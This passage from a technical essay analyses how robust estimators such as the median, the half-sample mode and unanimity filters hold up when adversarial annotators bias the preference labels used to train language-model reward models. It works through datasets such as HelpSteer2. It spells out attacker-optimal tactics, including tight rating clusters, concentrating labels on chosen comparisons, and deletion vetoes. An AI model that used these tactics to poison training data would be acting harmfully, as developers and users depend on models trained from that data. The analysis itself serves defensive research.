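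The proof limits the estimate to the range of honest values plus R on either side, which is a wide region. The median always stays within the range of honest values when fewer than half the values are bad.

### Eight ratings

The five honest ratings from before illustrate the difference. Their half-sample mode is 4.95. Suppose three more annotators want to raise the score, making 37.5% of the eight ratings bad.

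If all three enter 9.0, the candidates for the shortest run of four are:

- 4.2 to 5.5, with a range of 1.3
- 4.8 to 6.0, with a range of 1.2
- runs that include a 9.0, with ranges of at least 3.0

The estimator keeps the second run. Within it, the closest pair is 4.8 and 5.1, so the estimate is 4.95, the same as without the bad ratings. If the three annotators enter 6.5 instead, the run 6.0, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 has a range of 0.5, so the estimator keeps that run. The next step keeps two of the identical ratings, and the estimate is 6.5.

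| Bad ratings | Mean | Median | Shorth | Half-sample mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.12 | 5.1 | 5.13 | 4.95 |
| 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 | 6.58 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 4.95 |
| 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 6.01 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 4.95 |
| 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 5.64 | 5.75 | 6.38 | 6.5 |

The more moderate false rating distorts the half-sample mode more and the mean less. The median is 5.75 in all three attacks because it doesn't depend on how far out the bad ratings are. In the third row the bad ratings also start at 6.5, but they differ from one another and have no effect on the half-sample mode.

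If three attackers all give the same rating above 6.0, the half-sample mode equals that rating as long as it is less than 1.2 above 6.0, because the narrowest run of honest ratings has a range of 1.2. The attackers' best choice is therefore just under 7.2, which puts the estimate more than a point above every honest rating. If they go slightly higher, the estimate drops back to 4.95.

### Bickel and Frühwirth's simulations

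Bickel and Frühwirth compared the median with six mode estimators on a much larger scale. They drew honest values from a normal, a lognormal and a Pareto distribution. The last two have long right tails. They replaced 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of each sample with bad values from a very narrow normal distribution centred on the honest distribution's 99.99th percentile. For normal data, the bad values were centred about 3.7 standard deviations above the honest centre, with a spread of 0.01. They generated 10,000 samples for every combination and measured the bias (average error) and the root mean square error, which also includes random variation.

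In samples of 1,000 normal values with 30% contamination, the half-sample mode had a bias of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the median and 3.718 for the kernel mode. The table gives the root mean square errors for the same sample size, in standard deviations of the honest data.

| Bad values | Median | Shorth | Kernel mode | Half-sample mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.171 | 0.240 |
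| 10% | 0.146 | 0.109 | 0.155 | 0.246 |
| 20% | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.131 | 0.251 |
| 30% | 0.568 | 0.088 | 3.718 | 0.260 |
| 40% | 0.969 | 1.805 | 3.718 | 2.098 |

The half-sample mode's error hardly changes with up to 30% contamination. At 40%, it jumps to more than twice the median's error, although both estimators have a breakdown point of one half.

The first halving explains this. With 40% bad values, a run of half the sample that avoids them must contain five sixths of the honest values, which span 2.77 standard deviations. A run that contains the whole bad cluster and the top sixth of the honest values spans about 2.75. The two runs are almost the same length, so which one the estimator selects depends on chance. The half-sample mode's bias of 1.172 is just under a third of the distance to the cluster, which is consistent with the estimate landing on the bad cluster in nearly a third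 of samples and close to the truth in the rest.

The kernel mode fails earlier, and more data makes it worse. At 30% contamination, its bias was −0.001 with 100 values, 1.759 with 500 and 3.718 with 1,000. Bickel and Frühwirth's rule shrinks the bandwidth in proportion to n^(−1/5). As the bumps narrow, those on the tight cluster add up to a higher peak than those on the spread-out honest values.

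On clean data, the half-sample mode is less precise than the median. With 1,000 values its error is six times as large, and with 500 values its error (0.274) is about the same as the median's with only 20 (0.271). Going from 100 values to 1,000 reduces the median's error by 68% but the half-sample mode's by only 38%. The midpoint of the shortest half also improves slowly with more data. *Mixed-rates asymptotics* cites a proof by Kim and Pollard that its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for the median.

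In small samples, this imprecision can outweigh the protection. With 20 normal values, the median had a smaller root mean square error than the half-sample mode at every level of contamination, including 30% (0.655 against 0.791). With 100 values, the half-sample mode was better than the median only at 30%. The shorth usually did better than either when 20–30% of the values were bad, but it also fails at 40%. Preference datasets have far fewer labels per comparison than the smallest sample in these simulations.

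On lognormal data the half-sample mode does much better. With 1,000 values and 40% contamination, its root mean square error was 0.364, while the median's was 4.468. Bickel and Frühwirth measured each estimator against its own target, so the median's error is its distance from the true median, not from the mode. Skewness is only part of the explanation. The bad values were also much farther away, relative to the spread of the honest ones, than in the normal case. The 99.99th percentile of this lognormal distribution is about 112, while five sixths of the honest values fit into an interval about seven wide. A run that includes the bad cluster would have to span more than 100, so it is never close to the shortest.

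Even here, a parametric mode estimator did better than the half-sample mode, with an error of only 0.116. It transforms the data to look as normal as possible, estimates the centre and spread with the median and the median deviation, and uses these to calculate the mode of the original data. This works well if a power transformation can make the honest data roughly normal, as it can for lognormal data. Bickel and Frühwirth recommend the half-sample mode mainly for skewed data with heavy contamination, and suggest that the median may be more suitable when skewness is low and outliers are few.

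When data is skewed, the choice of what to estimate also matters. For the 1930 populations of 49 cities, Bickel and Frühwirth give a mean of 128,000, a median of 79,000 and a half-sample mode of 50,000. These figures measure different properties of the data, so replacing a mean with a mode changes the result even when, as here, none of the data is bad.

### Tight clusters

If the bad values are far away, estimators that give them no weight do better in theory. Klooster and Nielsen consider outliers that all lie beyond the largest good value. The median then keeps a fixed error however large the sample is. The error of a redescending estimator such as Tukey's shrinks to zero as the sample grows, provided the outliers become ever more distant and their share stays below Huber's threshold.

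But attackers can choose a different distance. If the honest values are normal and 30% of a large sample is a tight bad cluster, the shortest half made up of only honest values spans 2.13 standard deviations. A half that includes the cluster also needs honest values equal to 20% of the sample, and these extend down to 0.56 standard deviations above the centre. The half-sample mode therefore falls in the cluster if the cluster is less than about 2.7 standard deviations out. The same calculation for other shares gives the following errors when the cluster is at the greatest distance where this still happens.

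| Bad values | Error of the half-sample mode | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 0.97 |

Bickel and Frühwirth happened to place their cluster at 3.72 standard deviations, almost exactly the critical distance for 40% contamination. If they had placed it at 2.5, the half-sample mode would already have failed at 30% contamination, the level at which it performs best in their simulations.

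The cluster also has to be tight. In an example from Frühwirth and Waltenberger, 364 good values and 136 bad ones are equally spread out. Moving the centre of the bad group from six standard deviations away to three did not affect the half-sample mode, but it clearly biased their own redescending estimator. Tyler notes that a majority of bad values, which would break the median, cannot break a redescending estimator if they are more spread out than the good ones.

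The median and the half-sample mode thus have the same breakdown point but opposite weaknesses. Bad values that are scattered or distant, and all on one side, shift the median but barely affect the half-sample mode. A tight cluster of bad values near the honest ones can pull the half-sample mode towards it, while shifting the median no further than scattered or distant values would. Annotators who make independent mistakes tend to produce scattered values. Those who share a bias or agree on a rating produce a cluster, and if they know roughly what honest annotators will enter, they can place it where it distorts the estimate most.

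## What is left of the breakdown point when a label only says A or B?

When annotators give numerical ratings, a bad rating can be far from the honest ones, and an estimator such as the half-sample mode works by leaving out distant values. A label that only names A or B can't be distant in this way, and unless the honest annotators are unanimous, a bad label for B looks the same as the labels from honest annotators who chose B.

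The classical breakdown point doesn't help here, because the share of labels for A can't go to infinity, so even the mean counts as unbreakable. Let p be the share of honest annotators who prefer A. If a share ε of all annotators is bad, the mean of the labels (1 for A, 0 for B) lies between (1 − ε)p, when the bad annotators all choose B, and (1 − ε)p + ε, when they all choose A. The lower end is εp below the honest mean and the upper end is ε(1 − p) above it, so the shift never exceeds ε.

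Bradley-Terry training fits the log-odds, which can go to infinity without the majority preference changing. If four of five annotators prefer A, changing the single label for B makes the log-odds infinite. This gives a formal breakdown point of 1/5, although A now wins by more than before and making B win would take two changes. A penalty on large values keeps the log-odds finite. Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, proves that a linear ranking model fitted with such a penalty keeps finite coefficients no matter how much of the data is corrupt.

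Statisticians facing this problem in other settings have redefined breakdown. Xuming He suggests that a classifier breaks down when it does no better than a random guess. For rankings, Werner counts it as breakdown when the coefficients change sign, because an inverted ranking is worse than a random one. Compass directions can't go to infinity either, and Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, discuss a definition in which an estimated direction breaks down when it turns by 180°. When the only outputs are A and B, the equivalent is a change of winner.

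### How many bad labels change the winner?

Suppose A leads among the honest labels with a share a, and every bad annotator promotes B, which has a share b of the honest labels. Of all the labels, A then has (1 − ε)a and B has (1 − ε)b + ε. The two tie when

(1 − ε)(a − b) = ε.

The difference a − b is the honest margin Δ. Solving for ε gives the reversal threshold, the smallest contamination share that changes which option wins:

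reversal threshold = Δ/(1 + Δ).

This share produces a tie, and any larger share makes B win. With only two options, a = p and b = 1 − p, so Δ = 2p − 1 and the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p). Bickel and Frühwirth's formula for the modal interval, P/(1 + P), is the special case in which no honest label falls where the bad ones do, so b = 0 and Δ = P.

The threshold is different for an attacker who tampers with existing labels. Flipping a label from A to B narrows the gap by two, so the attacker must flip a share Δ/2 of the labels to close it. Deleting a label for A narrows the gap by only one, so the attacker must delete a share Δ.

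| Honest share for A | Threshold for bad annotators | Threshold for flipping labels | Threshold for deleting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 44% | 40% | 80% |
| 70% | 29% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 17% | 10% | 20% |
| 55% | 9% | 5% | 10% |

The threshold is one half, the breakdown point of the median and the half-sample mode, only in the first row, where honest annotators all agree. In the earlier example of the longer answer, the threshold was 17%, so a fifth of the annotators was enough to make B win.

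Bad annotators who only lean towards B do less damage. If each picks B with probability q, the 1 in the denominator becomes 2q − 1. When 60% of honest labels are A and q = 70%, the threshold rises from 17% to 33%.

Some comparisons are much closer than others. If every pair were equally contested, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would imply an honest share of about 84% and a threshold of about 40%. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted how often annotators favoured opposite responses, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. It found such splits in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2. The threshold is 33% if the population divides three to one, and zero if it divides evenly.

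Thin margins also make public leaderboards fragile. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, ranks models by their Bradley-Terry scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most influenced the gap between two models, deleted them and refitted the scores. Deleting 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed which model ranked first. The table's thresholds do not apply directly because the fit pools votes on many models, but here too the sensitivity depended on the gap between the scores. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust.

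### Why the mode has the same threshold as the mean

Suppose n annotators label one pair and k of them choose A.

- The mode is A if k > n − k.
- The median of the coded labels is 1 if more than half of them are 1, so if k > n/2.
- The mean is above one half if k/n > 1/2.

All three conditions reduce to k > n/2. The Bradley-Terry margin fitted to this pair alone, log(k/(n − k)), is positive under the same condition. Because these conditions depend only on the label counts, the three rules give the same winner whatever share of the annotators is bad and however they chose their labels. Replacing the mean with the mode on a single binary comparison therefore adds no resistance to reversal.

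The more elaborate mode estimators do not help either. The shortest half of a set of zeros and ones consists entirely of the majority value, so the shorth and the half-sample mode return it. The kernel mode places a bump on 0 and a bump on 1, and its highest point is always on the side of the larger group. (Exact ties need a separate rule.)

No rule that treats the two options alike can do better from these labels alone. At the reversal threshold, exactly half of the labels favour A. Swapping the names of the options leaves such data unchanged, so the rule has no basis for choosing. Beyond the threshold, A might have 40% of the labels. A rule that still picked A would, by symmetry, pick B whenever B had 40%, so it would be wrong on clean data in which 60% of annotators prefer A. Davies and Gather's addendum uses the same kind of symmetry to show that the breakdown point of a direction is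 at most one half, and much lower when the data are widely dispersed.

### Strength

The mean and the mode do differ in how they treat the strength of a preference. If 90% of honest annotators prefer A, and a fifth of all annotators are adversaries who choose B, A's share of the labels (the mean) falls from 90% to 72%. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.94, but the mode is still A. The table gives the same calculation for other honest shares.

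| Honest share for A | Log-odds, no bad labels | Log-odds, 20% bad | Mode, no bad labels | Mode, 20% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.34 | A | A |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.94 | A | A |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.24 | A | A |
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.24 | A | B |
| 51% | 0.04 | −0.37 | A | B |

Averaging compresses strong preferences most. If a fifth of annotators are adversarial and vote for B, the log-odds for A can't exceed log 4, about 1.39, even if the honest annotators unanimously prefer A. The mode stays at A as long as more than 62.5% of honest annotators prefer it, and flips to B below that. On the 55% pair, the averaged label moves from a weak lean towards A to a similarly weak lean towards B, but the mode switches from a full-strength A to a full-strength B.

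The mode also loses information when every label is honest, because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action goes well four times in five, 60% of people prefer the good result to the mediocre one (a reward margin of 0.41), and 99% prefer the mediocre result to the catastrophe (a margin of 4.60). The risky action's expected reward relative to the safe one is then 0.8 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 4.60, or about −0.6. If the labels are majority votes and the model fits the same margin M to both comparisons, that expected reward becomes 0.8M − 0.2M = 0.6M, so the risky action scores higher than the safe one.

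An average can't distinguish bad annotators from honest disagreement. Log-odds of 0.94 could come from a 90% preference with a fifth of annotators bad, or from honest annotators, 72% of whom prefer A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that Bradley-Terry can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. They instead fit a mean reward and a variance for each response. Comparisons alone can't determine both, since multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. They therefore add two coarse labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. These labels help distinguish weak preferences from divided ones, but they don't help identify which dissenters are bad annotators.

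### What hard labels do to a Bradley-Terry fit

A hard label records one winner, while a soft label records the share c of annotators who chose A. Training on each annotator's vote separately amounts to using soft labels, because the log-likelihood for a pair depends only on that share and the number of votes. A developer loses information only by collapsing the votes into a single majority label.

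In practice, the two ways of keeping the votes may still give different results in training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares them on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with many human labels each. Training on individual votes worked better than training on soft labels when only a few annotations per image were available, but both did equally well with the full distribution of votes.

With a soft label, the fitted margin m = r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds of c, as before. With a hard label, the slope of the log-likelihood is 1 − σ(m), which is positive at every m, so no finite margin maximizes the likelihood. Training slows as the margin grows, because the slope shrinks from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5.

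Something else, such as a penalty of λm²/2, has to stop the margin m from growing. With that penalty, the best margin for one hard label for A satisfies 1 − σ(m) = λm. For a soft label of 0.9, it satisfies 0.9 − σ(m) = λm.

| Penalty λ | Margin from a hard label | Margin from a soft label of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

As the penalty weakens, the soft-label margin approaches 2.20, the log-odds of the annotators' preference. The hard-label margin keeps growing, so its size depends on the developer's choice of λ and not on how many annotators preferred A.

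Soft labels solve this only if each pair gets enough votes. For one of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. If 90% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen annotators will all choose A about 66% of the time, which makes the soft label 1, the same as a hard label.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how much harm a single hard label can do. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the data compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. That one comparison favors the third option with probability 27%, and when it does, the fit places the third option infinitely far above the first. Their remedy gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's own predicted probabilities during training, so that rarely compared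 pairs have little effect. This protects against having too few labels but offers no obvious protection against biased ones, because on pairs with many comparisons the method learns the distribution of all the labels, including the bad ones.

Very large margins also make predictions about other pairs unstable. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), 99% of labels favour i over k and 2% favour k over j. Two models both learn the 2% correctly, but one learns 99.99% for the first pair and the other learns 98.01%. Log-odds add under Bradley-Terry, so the first model predicts that i beats j 99.5% of the time and the second predicts 50.1%. Hard labels push a model towards such extreme probabilities, where small differences in fit have large effects. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026)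 calls the drift of preference probabilities towards 1 a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a penalty that keeps the optimal margin finite.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B. On MultiPref pairs where annotators largely agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the chosen response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every vote. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. But the models trained on every vote still gave divided pairs margins similar to those for agreed pairs. To tell the two apart, a reward model has to predict from the text which comparisons will divide people.

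In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) make the best argument for majority labels. They analyse a linear classifier trained on labels from m people per item and find that majority labels inflate the fitted coefficients by a factor of about √m. The model learns how often a majority chooses A rather than how often individuals do. If 70% of individuals prefer A, a majority of five does so 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98% of the time.

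When the model describes the labelling process correctly, using every label is also more precise. With m labels per item, the variance of the classifier's direction falls in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for majority labels. When the model is wrong about how label noise depends on the item, adding labellers no longer reduces the variance if every label is used, but majority labels keep their 1/√m rate. Majority voting is therefore robust to this kind of modelling error. But Cheng and colleagues assume that all labellers share the same classifier and err independently, so their result does not cover annotators who push labels in one direction.

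### Graded labels

On a scale from −3 (B is much better) to 3 (A is much better), the mean, median and mode can give different winners. The table shows two invented examples with 100 annotators each. In the first, 20 bad annotators all enter −3, and in the second, 10 all enter −1.

| Labels | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, 80 honest | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0.43 | 2 | 2 |
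| With 20 bad | 30 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 48 | 0 | −0.26 | −1 | 2 |
| Second example, 90 honest | 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 22 | 17 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| With 10 bad | 3 | 6 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 17 | 0.70 | 1 | −1 |

In the first example, only the mode still favours A, because A's supporters all chose the same grade while B's honest supporters are spread over three grades. Even if the bad annotators pick the grade that suits them best, they must make up 31% of all annotators to reverse the mode, compared with 17% for the median and 12% for the mean.

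The second example shows the opposite pattern. Although 70% of the honest annotators prefer A, their labels are spread over three grades, so the most common grade leads by only six labels. Adversaries can reverse the mode if they make up just over 6% of annotators, while the median withstands up to 29% and the mean up to 23%.

The mode is more resistant in the first example because it leaves out honest labels that differ from the most common grade. Suppose all 100 annotators are honest, 45 enter 2, and the other 55 are spread over −1, −2 and −3, with no more than 20 on any one grade. The mode is still 2, so A wins even though most annotators prefer B. Reducing each label to its direction before voting avoids this, but it lowers the threshold in the first example to 17%, the same as the median's.

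Some developers keep the grades and build them into the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe several ways of doing this. One multiplies the loss for a label by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. Another turns the grades into soft labels, for example 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better". They object that developers choose these numbers by hand, and propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. (That doesn't remove the need for a penalty. They prove that if a model can place every training label in the correct grade, the solutions are unbounded without one.)

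Graded labels also give bad annotators more influence. Suppose every honest annotator reports a slight preference, with weight 1, and every bad annotator reports the strongest preference for B, with weight 3. The fitted margin changes sign when (1 − ε)Δ = 3ε, so the reversal threshold is Δ/(3 + Δ). If 70% of honest annotators prefer A, the threshold is 12%, compared with 29% when labels record only direction. With the soft labels above, a false "significantly better" is 0.45 from one half, while an honest "slightly better" is 0.25 from it. Each bad label therefore counts 1.8 times as much as an honest one, and the threshold is 18%.

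A majority vote on direction can therefore resist reversal better than a weighted average when honest preferences are mild. When the majority feels strongly, the weighted average can be more resistant. If 55% of honest annotators give A a 3 and the rest give B the weakest grade, adversaries must make up 29% of all annotators to reverse the weighted average but only 9% to reverse the vote.

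## How much protection does a mode give with one to five labels per comparison?

If honest annotators all agree, a majority vote among thousands of annotators gives the honest answer as long as fewer than half of them are bad. A real comparison has only a few labels, often just one, and the number that come from bad annotators varies by chance.

### Labels per comparison

A single contractor labelled most of InstructGPT's comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released the same year, also has one label per comparison. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and the company did not select workers by how often they agreed. To "simulate typical RLHF data collection" with MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues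 randomly kept one of the four labels on each pair.

Companies publish little about the data behind their models. Meta, for example, disclosed only that it used over a million binary comparisons for Llama 2, according to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). More is known about public datasets, which vary a lot. The figures below for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment.

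| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 169,352 | 1 |
| PRISM | 2024 | 27,172 | 1 |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 | 4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 | mostly 3 to 5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 | at least 10 annotators on 2,582 prompts |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 2026 | 6,858 | 1 |

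There is no clear trend towards more labels per comparison. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released Arena Webdev Preferences, in which users asked two hidden models to build a website and voted for the one they preferred, so each pair has one vote. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in videos, offers 574 comparisons with majority-vote labels and a newer set of 2,096 with a single annotator each. But *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters for every prompt.

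With one label per comparison, a mode gives no protection because there are no other labels to outvote a bad one. If 20% of annotators are bad, 20% of comparisons carry a bad annotator's label, and those labels are diluted only if the reward model averages over similar comparisons during training.

### Panels of three, five and seven

Suppose a platform assigns annotators at random from a large pool, a share ε of the pool is bad, and honest annotators all agree. With an odd number n of labels, the bad annotators win a majority vote when they hold more than half of the panel, which happens with probability

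Σ C(n, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n. For three labels and ε = 0.2, this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

| Bad annotators in the pool | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 7 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
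| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

All these shares are below the breakdown point of one half, but with 30% bad annotators and five labels per comparison, the bad annotators still decide about one comparison in six.

An even number of labels makes ties possible. With four labels and 20% bad annotators, the bad ones win outright on only 2.7% of comparisons, but another 15.4% end two against two, and the tie-breaking rule decides them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows how much the handling of ties can matter in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers label each pair. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "expert majority" depends on the convention for handling ties in about half the dataset. Depending on that convention, the experts and the crowdworkers favoured opposite responses on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other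 and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, so agreement between two labels can reflect which group did the labelling.

Honest annotators rarely all agree. In *TASTE*, the average rank correlation between two raters' overall preferences is about 0.16, so they order a pair of designs the same way about 58% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, raters would split 70–30 on each one. The next table gives the chance that the majority picks the better response if each honest annotator has a 70% chance of doing so.

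| Labels | No bad annotators | 20% guess at random | 20% always pick the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 56% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% | 59% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% | 61% |
| 7 | 87% | 82% | 63% |

For a 70–30 split, going from one label to five raises accuracy by 14 points if all annotators are honest. If 20% of annotators always answer wrongly, the same four extra labels add only 5 points. Because 20% is below the 29% reversal threshold for this split, a large enough panel would still get almost every comparison right, but it would need about 65 labels per comparison to reach the 84% accuracy of five honest annotators. Careless annotators who guess do much less damage because half of their guesses are right.

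These figures apply when honest annotators err independently and the platform assigns annotators at random. Suppose instead that annotators can choose their own tasks, adversarial annotators supply 20% of all labels, and every comparison gets five labels. The adversarial annotators then supply an average of one label per comparison. They never win a comparison if they spread those labels evenly and the honest annotators agree, but they can win a third of all comparisons by putting three labels on each one they target. With one label per comparison, they would win only a fifth, so majority voting makes this attack more effective.

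Larger panels also mean fewer comparisons for the same number of labels. At 20% bad annotators, 10,000 labels can cover 10,000 comparisons with one label each, 2,000 of them wrong, or 2,000 comparisons with five labels each, about 116 of them wrong. Which set trains the better reward model depends on how well training averages out wrong labels.

### HelpSteer2 and the three closest labels

HelpSteer2 is the best-documented attempt to protect a preference dataset by combining several labels per item. NVIDIA's contractor, Scale AI, supplied about 1,000 annotators, who rated single responses for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the ratings differed by more than two points. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of the responses had five.

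NVIDIA then averaged the three ratings closest together, as it later did for HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of ratings 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 in their slides on HelpSteer2. The mean of all five is 0.8, but the three closest are all 0, so their average is 0.

This rule is nearly the shorth, the mean of the half of the data that lies closest together. With five ratings, half rounded up is three, so the two methods are the same apart from ties and rounding. With three ratings, the rule keeps all of them and gives an ordinary mean. Most HelpSteer2 items had only three ratings, so this step didn't protect them. Their protection came from the test that decides whether to ask two more annotators, but a moderately false rating can fail to trigger it. Suppose two honest annotators enter 3. If the third enters 0, two more annotators join, and if they also enter 3, the result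 is 3. If the third enters 1, nobody else joins, and the mean falls to 2.33.

The same test lets bad annotators keep a panel small. Suppose honest annotators all agree and 20% of annotators are bad. If the bad ones always rate three points lower, two more annotators join whenever the first three disagree, and the bad ones end up with a majority on 5.8% of items, the same as with a full panel of five. If they stay within two points of the honest rating, the panel remains at three and they hold a majority on 10.4% of items.

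### What raised the agreement

NVIDIA measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first data to 0.706, then to 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose three closest ratings still spanned more than two points.

The slides attribute the first rise to work with the contractor on interpreting the guidelines. The paper lists more causes: clarifying the guidelines, keeping only the three closest ratings, having humans review every annotation at least twice, and removing annotators whom the contractor considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The three-closest rule's contribution to the rise is therefore unknown. In total, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

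Disagreement is also a poor indicator of error, so filtering it out removes many differences of taste along with mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who obtained and released HelpSteer2's individual annotations, calculated a kappa of 0.389 without the filtering. In a sample of the pairs that divided annotators, they found that errors in the responses contributed to 24% of the disagreements and verbosity to 44%.

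Wang and colleagues tested two of the steps separately on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has direct comparisons instead of ratings. They trained reward models on differently filtered versions of the dataset and evaluated them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Three closest labels, widely split comparisons removed | 93.7 |
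| Three closest labels, widely split comparisons kept | 92.7 |
| All labels, widely split comparisons kept | 92.3 |

Removing the split comparisons raised RewardBench accuracy by a full point, and averaging the three closest labels instead of all of them raised it by 0.4. The 0.4-point gain is weak evidence for the aggregation rule, because sampling error alone is about half a point for one such score and the researchers used RewardBench results to choose among saved versions of each model. Each averaging method also did better than the other in two of the benchmark's four categories. The experiment may understate the rule's benefit, since the two methods are identical on comparisons with only three labels. It does not measure resistance to deliberate attack, because the labels came from ordinary annotators whom Scale AI had already screened.

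### Consensus and deletion

The HelpSteer2-Preference rule is stricter than a majority vote. Besides widely split comparisons, it excludes those where the mean of the three closest labels rounds to zero. If those three labels disagree about the direction but span no more than two points, they must be −1, −1, 1 or −1, 1, 1, and both means round to zero. A comparison is therefore used for training only if its three closest labels all favour the same response. With only three labels, all the annotators must favour the same response. The two exclusions removed about 30% of the comparisons and brought kappa to 0.878.

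Keeping only comparisons with unanimous labels is very effective against reversals. If 20% of annotators reverse their labels and the honest ones agree, three labels are unanimously wrong 0.8% of the time and unanimously right 51.2% of the time. Only 1.5% of the remaining comparisons are wrong, compared with 10.4% under a majority vote, but this rule discards nearly half of the data. *MER 2026* discarded an even larger share for its test set, where three annotators judged each of 1,000 samples and only the 380 with a consensus were kept.

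But a single bad annotator on a panel of three can now delete any comparison by voting against the other two. If the deletions all favour one side, they can distort the data more than a majority vote would. Suppose honest annotators unanimously prefer the longer response on half of the pairs and the shorter one on the other half, and 20% of all annotators always pick the longer response.

| How three labels become training data | Share won by the longer response |
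|---|---|
| Honest annotators only | 50% |
| Majority vote | 55% |
| Every label kept | 60% |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 66% |

The biased annotators never vote against the longer response, so all the pairs it should win remain. Their votes remove almost half of the pairs that the shorter response should win. The remaining labels are unanimous and almost all correct, but a reward model trained on them could still learn to favour length.

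In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same three-closest rule to a much larger dataset, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Kappa reached 0.890, which they credit to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together. They also removed any sample for which at least one annotator chose "neither response is valid", so every annotator had a veto. If 20% of annotators are bad, 49% of three-label comparisons and 67% of five-label ones have at least one bad annotator who could veto them, though a contractor would probably notice someone who rejected half of their tasks.

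Despite high annotator agreement, the resulting reward models were less accurate when the worse response was verbose. The model trained on the English data scored the better response higher 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% when the worse one was verbose. For the model trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, although annotators had agreed less (a kappa of 0.857, compared with about 0.895 for the other subsets). The multilingual data also had different prompts and annotators from a different contractor, so this comparison cannot show what caused the difference.

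### Careless annotators and colluding ones

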